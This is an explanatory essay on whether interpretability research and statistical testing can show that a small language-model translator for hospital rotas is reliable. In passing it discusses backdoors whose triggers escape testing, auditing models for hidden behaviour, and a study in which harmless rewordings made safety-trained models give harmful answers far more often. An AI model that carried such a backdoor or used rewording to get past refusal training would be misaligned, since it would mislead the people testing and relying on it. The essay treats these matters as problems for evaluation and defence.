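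Most of the 331 million connections, or virtual weights, have very little effect on the model's loss. That loss is 3.38 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 8.32 for giving every token the same probability, so training reduced the loss by 4.94 nats. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raises the loss by 0.01 nats, or 0.2% of that reduction. Removing 85% raises it by 0.07 nats, or 1.4%. But removing 99%, which leaves about as many virtual weights as the original model has parameters, does serious damage.

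After the 85% cut, about 50 million connections remain, and nobody has explained most of them. Better sorting is unlikely to help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. The team estimated that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take about 45 million. Even 8 million is nearly three times the number of parameters in the model.

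Connections that remain after the cut can still be misleading. One feature responds to line breaks in repetitive code. Its response depends mainly on the signal that arrives through attention and on negative connections that stop it from responding to ordinary spaces. Its largest positive connections come from positions in the text, which could suggest that it tracks position, but two sets of position connections nearly cancel each other out.

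The team suspects that tokens and features are the wrong units for a short description. If the model sorts tokens by language or part of speech, one rule about word endings might replace thousands of separate connections. Nobody has yet found units that make this model simple to describe.

### Splitting a larger model into pieces

Braun and colleagues tried different units on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They work with Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. Their method, parameter decomposition, splits up the model's own weights, so there is no second network whose features might differ from the original's. It works like this:

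1. Write each of the model's 24 main weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces, 38,912 in all. A piece measures how strongly one pattern is present in the activations and adds another pattern in proportion.
2. Train a helper network to estimate, for every token, how important each piece is on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Switch off the unimportant pieces, partly or completely. Do this in random combinations, and also in combinations that a search has chosen to do as much damage as possible.
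4. Adjust the pieces and the estimates until the output changes as little as possible and as few pieces as possible count as important.

After training, 9,972 pieces were in use, and an average token needed only 205 of them, or about 2%. Giving the method up to four times as much room did not increase the number in use, so its pieces do not split the way features do. Many have a recognisable job. One responds to forms of "to be", but mostly affects the output after words such as "it" and "there". (The mechanism is crude, and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.)

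Braun and colleagues report "pretraining compute recovered" as a measure of how much of the model the pieces capture. A score of 10% means that the reduced model performs only as well as the original did after a tenth of its training.

| What stays switched on | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
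| Pieces with any importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every piece, scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Even all the pieces together fall short of 100%, because they do not add up exactly to the original weights. The other rows show how misleading a small rise in loss can be. Late in training, a model needs a lot of compute for each small improvement, so a rise of 0.13 nats is equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the compute. The result is still respectable by this measure, since the only comparable figure Braun and colleagues know of is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

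The decomposition does much worse against the deliberate search for damaging combinations. KL divergence measures how far the reduced model's probabilities are from the original's, and is 0 if they are identical. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability could score at most 10.8.

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
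| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Enough searching can therefore turn up pieces that all count as unimportant but whose removal leaves the model worse than useless, so the list of important pieces is incomplete. This does not show that a hostile request could do the same to a translator, because a request cannot switch off parts of the network.

The sentence "The princess lost" illustrates what an incomplete list leaves out. The model predicts "her" as the next word with a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of pieces that could make this prediction with everything else switched off, and found six. Some of them pass to the word "lost" the information that a princess is female, and others detect that a verb like "lost" often comes before a pronoun. Together, the six pieces give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model does.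 But they are not a complete explanation, because when the researchers used the search to choose which of the other pieces to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005.

An account that better withstood the search needed 150 pieces, including roughly the earlier six and many others that suppress competing predictions. The search still lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443, and Braun and colleagues did not try to interpret all 150 pieces. They also say that their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a particular sentence, but not the rule by which the pieces combine.

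Robustness matters because researchers want to combine explanations. Without it, someone could invent a separate piece for every sentence in the training data and, when explaining one sentence, call all the other pieces unimportant. Each explanation would reproduce the right output, but the collection would reveal nothing about how the model works. Requiring the unimportant pieces to be harmless in any combination rules this out. Explanations of "The princess lost" and "The prince lost" should then still work when researchers combine their pieces, and could eventually add up to an account of how the model handles pronouns.

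However, Braun and colleagues do not think an explanation should have to survive every possible attack. A strong enough search can exploit random noise in circuitry the model isn't using, so requiring explanations to survive it would exclude ones most people would accept. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring the decomposition to withstand the ablations people will realistically perform, on the inputs they will realistically use.

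Another way to test an explanation is to use it to change the model. Braun and colleagues picked a piece of the model that responds to the start of an emoticon and rewrote its output so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", the surprised face. The edit worked, but they had chosen this case because it looked easy, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples got the same result with fewer side effects.

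### Training a model to be easier to read

The methods so far try to untangle a model after it has been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle by training models on Python code with nearly all their weights forced to zero. A neuron with just a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

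Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. An automatic procedure removed as many parts as it could, by freezing each at its average activation, while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15 nats. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss.

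The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

A second circuit controls whether the model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. They could also cause mistakes by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. The long-list error even appeared in dense models of similar ability.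 An explanation that predicts mistakes nobody has yet seen is much more convincing than one that only accounts for known behaviour, and a hospital would want this kind of explanation for its translator.

Sparse models are clearer, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work to interpret.

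One proposal that would take less computation is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. In an early test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to use the other type. A bridged model could also save computation by covering only one narrow task. Translation into a formal language might be narrow enough, though nobody has tried it.

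### When a small circuit is the wrong one

In 2026 a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in most cases, and the circuits again looked easy to interpret. But several tests suggested that the circuits did not show what the full models were doing.

The first test used a nonsense task. The circuit had to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, instead of "he" and "she". No model would have learned this from stories. Yet the procedure found a circuit that did it with more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 parts compared with about 10 for the sensible version. So the procedure can assemble a circuit for a behaviour that the model does not have.

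In the second test, the model completed sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The examples used to find the circuit always paired a man with a woman, so two rules fitted them equally well:

- **Right rule:** the pronoun matches the first name.
- **Wrong rule:** the pronoun is the opposite of whatever would match the second name.

The rules disagree if both names are men's. For "when Leo was at the store, Peter urged", the right rule gives "him" and the wrong one gives "her". The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in such sentences. The researcher ran the procedure 100 times from different random starts. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many found a circuit that followed the wrong rule and almost never gave the right pronoun in these sentences. Some parts also changed roles. One responded to men's names in the full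 model and to women's names in the circuit.

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied that their team had seen the same thing. Someone who can switch off many parts of a large network can choose parts whose effects cancel out, and so get almost any result from a very small circuit. The six-piece account of "The princess lost" has this flaw. The researcher suggested the same remedy, which is to switch parts off in random combinations or in combinations chosen to make the account fail.

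Another commenter defended the circuits. The critique had cited earlier work in which a similar procedure found useful circuits in networks with random weights. The commenter thought this was just the known result that large random networks contain small ones that learn well. But the small networks in that result get further training, unlike those in the cited work, and the commenter conceded the point.

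The critique concerns the method of finding circuits and leaves open whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. Its author also removed parts of the model by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues had also removed only the circuit and left the rest of the model running. Performance on the task collapsed, so the full model does depend on those parts. They acknowledged that full confidence would require a stricter test, such as causal scrubbing.

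A later study avoids the problem by not looking for circuits at all. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights in the full model. For each weight they did the following:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where in a body of text the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model propose up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, each written as a small program. One rule, for example, was that the current token is "import" or "from".
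3. Put the weight back only where a rule applies, and then only where it does not apply.
4. Keep the rule that does best, and test it on new text.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 100 units. A rule passes if restoring the weight on the tokens where the rule applies undoes at least 75 units of that increase, and restoring it on all other tokens undoes at most 25. The rule can apply to at most half of all tokens, since a rule that always applied would explain nothing.

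| Model | Weights with a rule that passed on new text | Weights with a rule that passed reliably on ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, mixed text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude zero weights, which are trivial to explain. The figures in the first column are better known because they appear in the abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, as 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The stricter test cuts the code model's rate by more than half and reduces the dense models' rates to nearly zero. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model proposes the rules, although sparse models had higher rates than dense ones with all four language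 models tried.

A passing rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most of the rules are very simple and depend only on the current token or its neighbours. They cannot express, for example, that a phrase refers to a person, so a weight that responded to such phrases would count as unexplained. A translator needs this kind of information to work out who gets which weekend off.

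### Are ordinary neurons already legible?

In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire argued that this untangling may be unnecessary. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary dense model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

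The essay argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an image-recognition network, and Cammarata attributes it to flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. With an improved design, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Many of the remaining neurons that respond to odd combinations of things seem to have started with one thing and expanded from there. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

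A neuron can have a clear function even if the thousands of weights leading into it do not, so the results for neurons conflict less with those for single weights than they seem to.

A technical paper followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model has 35 billion parameters, but its neurons are divided into blocks called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. The main tests were these:

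- **Removing weak activations.** Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by 2.9%.
- **Predicting when a neuron fires.** AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- **Simulating a neuron.** Predicted activations, put in place of the real ones, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This applies to strong activations.
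- **Writing new text.** The descriptions helped produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is impressive because it goes beyond the examples used to write the description. But random text is an easy comparison, so the 95% is weaker evidence than it sounds. A description as broad as "medical topics" would do well against random passages even if the neuron responded only to text about night shifts. Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as a baseline in their analysis of what neurons do, which helps guard against seeing patterns where there are none.

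The 2.9% also needs careful interpretation, because a rise of a few per cent in the loss can correspond to a considerable drop in ability. In the model that Braun and colleagues studied, a 4.8% rise put performance back to where it had been about 27% of the way through training. The two models are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A sceptical test of the first result, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The paper also notes that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% omits an expert that is always switched on. Including it raises the share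 of active neurons the model keeps to about 18%.

Their second doubt is about why the neurons look so selective. In two other models built from experts, sorting tokens into groups with a standard method made neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. Some of the apparent selectivity may therefore come from the sorting. They have not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where they think the result could be different. They also plan to test Cammarata's 90% but have not done so yet.

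*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different objection. It recalls that people hoped interpretability would help them predict how models behave in new situations, so the prompts a study uses matter a great deal. On the ward, a description of a neuron that fits ordinary English might fail on the abbreviations in a manager's notes.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim that models are legible, so independent results are especially important. Some support its position. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John"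 in two unrelated contexts, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

They also found that a single fact is usually spread over many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviour in a fine-tuned model. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the job.

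### From these models to a usable translator

The studies measure such different things that their percentages do not form a single scale.

| Study | Size of model | Method | Share explained | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Circuits Thread | 2.9 million parameters | Listing virtual weights | 70% of connections can go, and tens of millions remain to interpret | Rise in loss after removal |
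| Braun and colleagues | 67 million parameters | Parameter decomposition | About 2% of pieces per token, recovering 8–27% of training compute | Random and hostile ablation |
| Gao and colleagues | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Sparse training | Small circuits for 20 tasks, 3 of them interpreted by hand | Ablation to average values |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Two small sparse models | A rule for each weight | 17–35% of nonzero weights, or 10–15% on the stricter test | Ablation on new text |
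| Cammarata | 32 billion parameters | Reading neurons | About 90% of neuron poles | Preliminary audit |
| Tigges and colleagues | 35 billion parameters | A description for each neuron | 95% accuracy in predicting whether a neuron fires | Comparison with random text |

Current translators have about 4 to 9 billion parameters. The smallest is about 60 times the size of the model that Braun and colleagues decomposed, and about 1,400 times the size of Anthropic's one-layer model. The methods that examine weights and circuits in detail have therefore never been applied to a model close to the size of a usable translator, and the sparse methods would make a translator far more expensive to build.

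Methods for describing neurons do scale to models of the right size. If Goodfire is right, a hospital could soon have a readable label for most of the neurons in its translator model. But each label describes only one neuron, and a translation involves a great many. In the Qwen3 family, inneratom-ai found that models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters need about 31,000 to 187,000 neurons for each token. At that rate, reading the six tokens of "every nurse gets a weekend off" would take about 190,000 to 1.1 million neuron activations. One of the labels might well be "weekend", but someone would still have to trace how other neurons use that neuron's output to find out whether the model treats Friday night as part of the weekend.

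## How far can testing predict what a small model will do?

A hospital can test a translator without having labels for its neurons. It can collect requests whose correct formulas it knows, run them through the model and count the mistakes. If the translator gets one request in twenty wrong, a few hundred trials will give a decent estimate of the error rate. Testing needs many more trials as the model improves, because the tester then has to show how rare failures are without having seen one.

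### How many flawless trials it takes

Suppose the translator fails on a fraction p of requests. The chance that it gets one request right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a translator with that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of managing it:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

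The number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is about 3 divided by the failure rate. A user's chance of meeting a failure also rises with the number of requests. If a translator fails once in 1,000 requests, a manager who makes 1,000 requests has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of meeting at least one failure.

| Failure rate | Flawless trials needed to rule it out | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 requests |
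|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 0.1% |

Published tests of translators are much smaller than this. If a model had correctly translated all 227 textbook statements in the test by Zhang and colleagues, the result would only have shown that its failure rate was below about 1.3%. If the model fails once during a test, the tester needs about 47,400 trials instead of 29,956 to make the same claim. Somebody also has to judge every answer. At five minutes per formula, judging 29,956 formulas would take one expert more than a year of full-time work.

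### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats trials as independent, like coin tosses, but a model's failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding model on each of 128 tasks. The model solved 10 tasks every time and 83 never, so the outcome varied on only 35. About a third of the variance came from differences between runs of the same task, and the rest from differences between tasks. By that measure, the 1,024 runs provide about as much information about the model's success on new tasks as one run on each of 180 different tasks.

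Sending "every nurse gets a weekend off" to the translator 30,000 times would therefore be little better than sending it once, and generating 30,000 requests from ten templates would not help much either. The trials have to differ in ways that affect the translation, and a tester who doesn't know how the model works can only guess which ways those are.

The formula also assumes that test requests come from the same source as the requests in use. Last year's requests become a poorer guide as managers change their habits and new wards bring new abbreviations. The failure rate on typical rotas is also little use if the solver picks unusual ones that the translator describes badly. A backdoor violates the assumption too, because the person who planted it can choose a trigger that no tester would think to type.

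### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem earlier with aircraft control software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software whose probability of failure could be at most one in a billion per ten-hour mission. One copy of a program that just met this standard would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

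Butler and Finelli of NASA examined two ways around this. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% to less than 0.1% per input over six stages of debugging. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the standard after 23 bugs were removed, but the last of these would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

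The other way is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But the independence needs evidence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Likewise, if a hospital has two translators and each fails once in 1,000 requests, the rate at which both fail together could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000. Showing directly that it is below one in a million would take 3 million trials.

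Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific grounds support only fairly modest claims of reliability. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception: a system needs far less testing time if it receives few inputs and testers can run it much faster than real life. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, even their strictest standard would take only 1.3 years. A translator might qualify, since a ward sends a handful of requests a day and a small model can translate many thousands overnight. However, Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. A program could do this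 if the testers started from formulas and generated English requests to match, but the test would again use the wrong kind of input because the requests would come from a program instead of a manager.

### Right once and right every time

Developers usually report how often a model is right on a single try, which can hide a lot of inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 prompts that people find easy. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and each family was based on a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they passed 85.8% of families on average when they had to answer every variant correctly across repeated runs.

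The models tested included smaller and faster ones. Across 12 representative models, the share of families passed consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, although each model could handle at least 98.5% of the families when given several tries. The weakest model was therefore able to handle almost every family but did so reliably for less than a fifth of them. A translator would probably do somewhat better than these figures suggest, because it reads only text and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

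The coding experiment has the same pattern. The model solved about 20% of the tasks on a single try, but over eight runs it solved 35% at least once and 8% every time.

### Why the same request can get different answers

Some inconsistency is deliberate, because most chatbots pick each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same answer.

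In practice, a model run at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed.

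The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if the two fours are added first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A busy server processes many people's requests in one batch, and its software changes the order of additions with the batch's size. A manager's formula could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

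Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the relevant operations so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical, but in a speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. The slowdown can be greater on larger systems. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request run this way cut the speed of everything running alongside it by 56%, and suggests that this is why people use the method mostly for debugging. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the faster operations and pads each batch to a fixed size while the model writes its answers. This made the system 15% to 324% faster than the earlier fix, with identical outputs. The guarantee covers only one combination of hardware, software version and number format, so an update could still change the answers.

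A hospital that runs a small translation model on its own machine, one request at a time, should avoid most of the problem, because the batch size never changes. A request that passed once would then keep passing. But a deterministic model can still make mistakes, which it will repeat whenever it gets the same request, and testing it on one sentence doesn't establish how it will translate another that differs by a word.

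### What a change of wording can do

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on 313 harmful requests of the kind developers train models to refuse. For each request, they compared a single answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

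| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's errors may have inflated the figures in the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mistakenly find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate is well below one in 10,000, at least for that model's answers, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

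They then had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request, with no attempt at trickery. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million tries. Asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", it would give one 28% of the time. This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, but a tester who tried only the original wording would have judged the model almost perfectly safe on that question.

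Refusing a request is a different task from translating one, and nobody knows whether a translator's error rate is as sensitive to rewording. The paraphrase study of Lean translations found that rewording often affected the result, though mostly by producing formulas that failed to compile. Running the translator at temperature 0 removes the danger from rare random answers, but not from rewording. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, now includes a test in its index for models that make decisions that checks whether a decision holds when someone moves or rewords the options, or negates the question.

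### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

A count of mistakes treats every success alike, but a tester who can see the model's probabilities can tell which successes were near misses. Suppose the translator writes the correct formula for two requests. If the swapped formula had a probability of one in a billion for the first request and one in three for the second, the second success is a warning.

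Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict the worst case among many more requests than they test. For each test request they measure p, the probability that the model's answer exhibits the unwanted behaviour. They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. In the upper tail, statistical theory suggests that the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ should be close to a straight line:

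log(share of requests above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of going wrong and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so it should halve again each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast would then be 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000, even though all 1,000 test requests could easily pass.

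The team, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models of the time, whose sizes Anthropic has not published. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases of potential misuse. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst request, it was that close 72% of the time, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

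Translation suits this approach, because formulas are short and one run of the model gives the exact probability of a particular wrong formula. But the tester has to know which wrong formula to look for. The forecasts also assume that real requests resemble the test requests and that the risk rises smoothly towards the extremes. A backdoor makes the risk jump suddenly when its trigger appears, so the ten highest scores in a test without the trigger would not reveal it.

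When the probability for a single request is itself too small to measure by repetition, researchers can use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer to correct for the alteration. With p(x) as the original model's probability of answer x, q(x) as the altered model's, and h(x) equal to 1 for a bad answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is:

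(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose the original translator writes the swapped formula once in 10,000 tries, and the altered translator writes it half the time. About 500 of 1,000 samples from the altered translator will contain the swapped formula. Each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, so the total is 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the original translator's failure rate of 0.0001. The original translator would probably have produced no swapped formulas in 1,000 tries.

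Angell and colleagues make the altered model by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, calculated from the difference between harmful and harmless examples. On models up to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. However, if the original translator sometimes fails in a way that the alteration doesn't make more likely, the samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

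Other methods look for rare inputs instead of rare answers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a particular token would be a model's most probable next token, given random inputs from a known distribution. Plain sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the token will almost certainly never appear in the sample in either case. They tried importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, and a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers and calculates how much of the distribution's tail would lead to the token. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better. The models were transformers with at most four layers, far from a usable translator. The distribution-fitting method is more like the mechanistic estimates that Hilton later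 asked for.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁸, for example, a program could find a level that a tenth of inputs reach, then a higher level that a tenth of those reach, and so on for eight steps. Each step needs a modest number of samples. The method targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, but again for one specified token.

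### Letting the translator decline

If a tester can't make failures rare enough, the hospital can let the translator pass difficult requests to a person. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a model's unreliable confidence into a guarantee. For the ward it might work like this:

1. Collect 999 past requests with known correct formulas.
2. For each one, record how surprising the translator finds the correct formula, measured in bits as in training.
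3. Sort the 999 values and take the 950th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new request, keep every candidate formula whose surprise is at or below the limit.

If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, its correct formula is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking, so the formula has at least a 95% chance of being within the limit. When only one formula remains, the translator uses it. When both ∀n ∃w and ∃w ∀n remain, it asks the manager which she meant. The procedure needs only the model's outputs and probabilities, so the model's size doesn't matter.

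The 95% is an average over all requests, so accuracy could be lower among requests that leave a single formula. If 60% of requests leave a single formula and all the failures fall among them, 1 in 12 of the formulas that the translator uses without asking would be wrong. Lowering the permitted error to 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 past requests with known answers, and the translator might then have to ask about almost everything.

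Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied the idea to ordinary prose in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their procedure removes the least certain claims from an answer until the remainder is probably all correct. They could guarantee this for 80% to 90% of answers while keeping most of the original text. In outbound translation, however, removing claims could do more harm than leaving the errors in. The manager would read fewer false statements about her rota, but she might not learn that Ana has three weekends off, because that claim could be removed too.

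### Proving how a network will behave

Formal verification checks whole ranges of inputs at once, including inputs nobody has tried. The simplest version carries intervals through the network instead of single numbers. If one input to a neuron lies between 0.9 and 1.1, another lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron computes twice the first minus the second, the result must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The program repeats this for each layer. If the interval for the right answer's score is entirely above the intervals for all the others, the network gives the right answer on every input in the range.

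Interval arithmetic gives ranges that are too wide because it doesn't track how quantities are related. If one neuron carries x, another carries −x and a third adds them, the result is always 0. But if x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic only shows that the sum lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors build up with every layer. More exact methods split the problem into cases, one where a particular ReLU is active and one where it isn't, but 50 ReLUs that could be in either state allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion.

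Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several properties of 300-ReLU networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Tools have improved greatly since, and VNN-COMP, an annual competition for them, has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But the properties to be proved for VGG-16 concern small changes to one particular picture, which are a tiny part of what the network can receive. Language models are harder still because attention multiplies activations by one another, which makes the intervals that bound them widen faster. Gross and colleagues did prove the accuracy of their transformers over every possible input, but those had one layer and about 8,300 parameters.

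For a translator, it is also unclear what to prove. Verification requires a formal definition of a correct translation, and if someone could write one for all of English, the hospital would not need a language model. A proof might instead cover a narrower property, such as that the translator puts ∀n before ∃w in every request built from a certain template, whichever nurse or ward the request names. This would rule out a backdoor triggered by a name within that template, which no amount of sampling can do. Nobody has produced such a proof for a model with billions of parameters.

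### Is a small model too weak to be dangerous?

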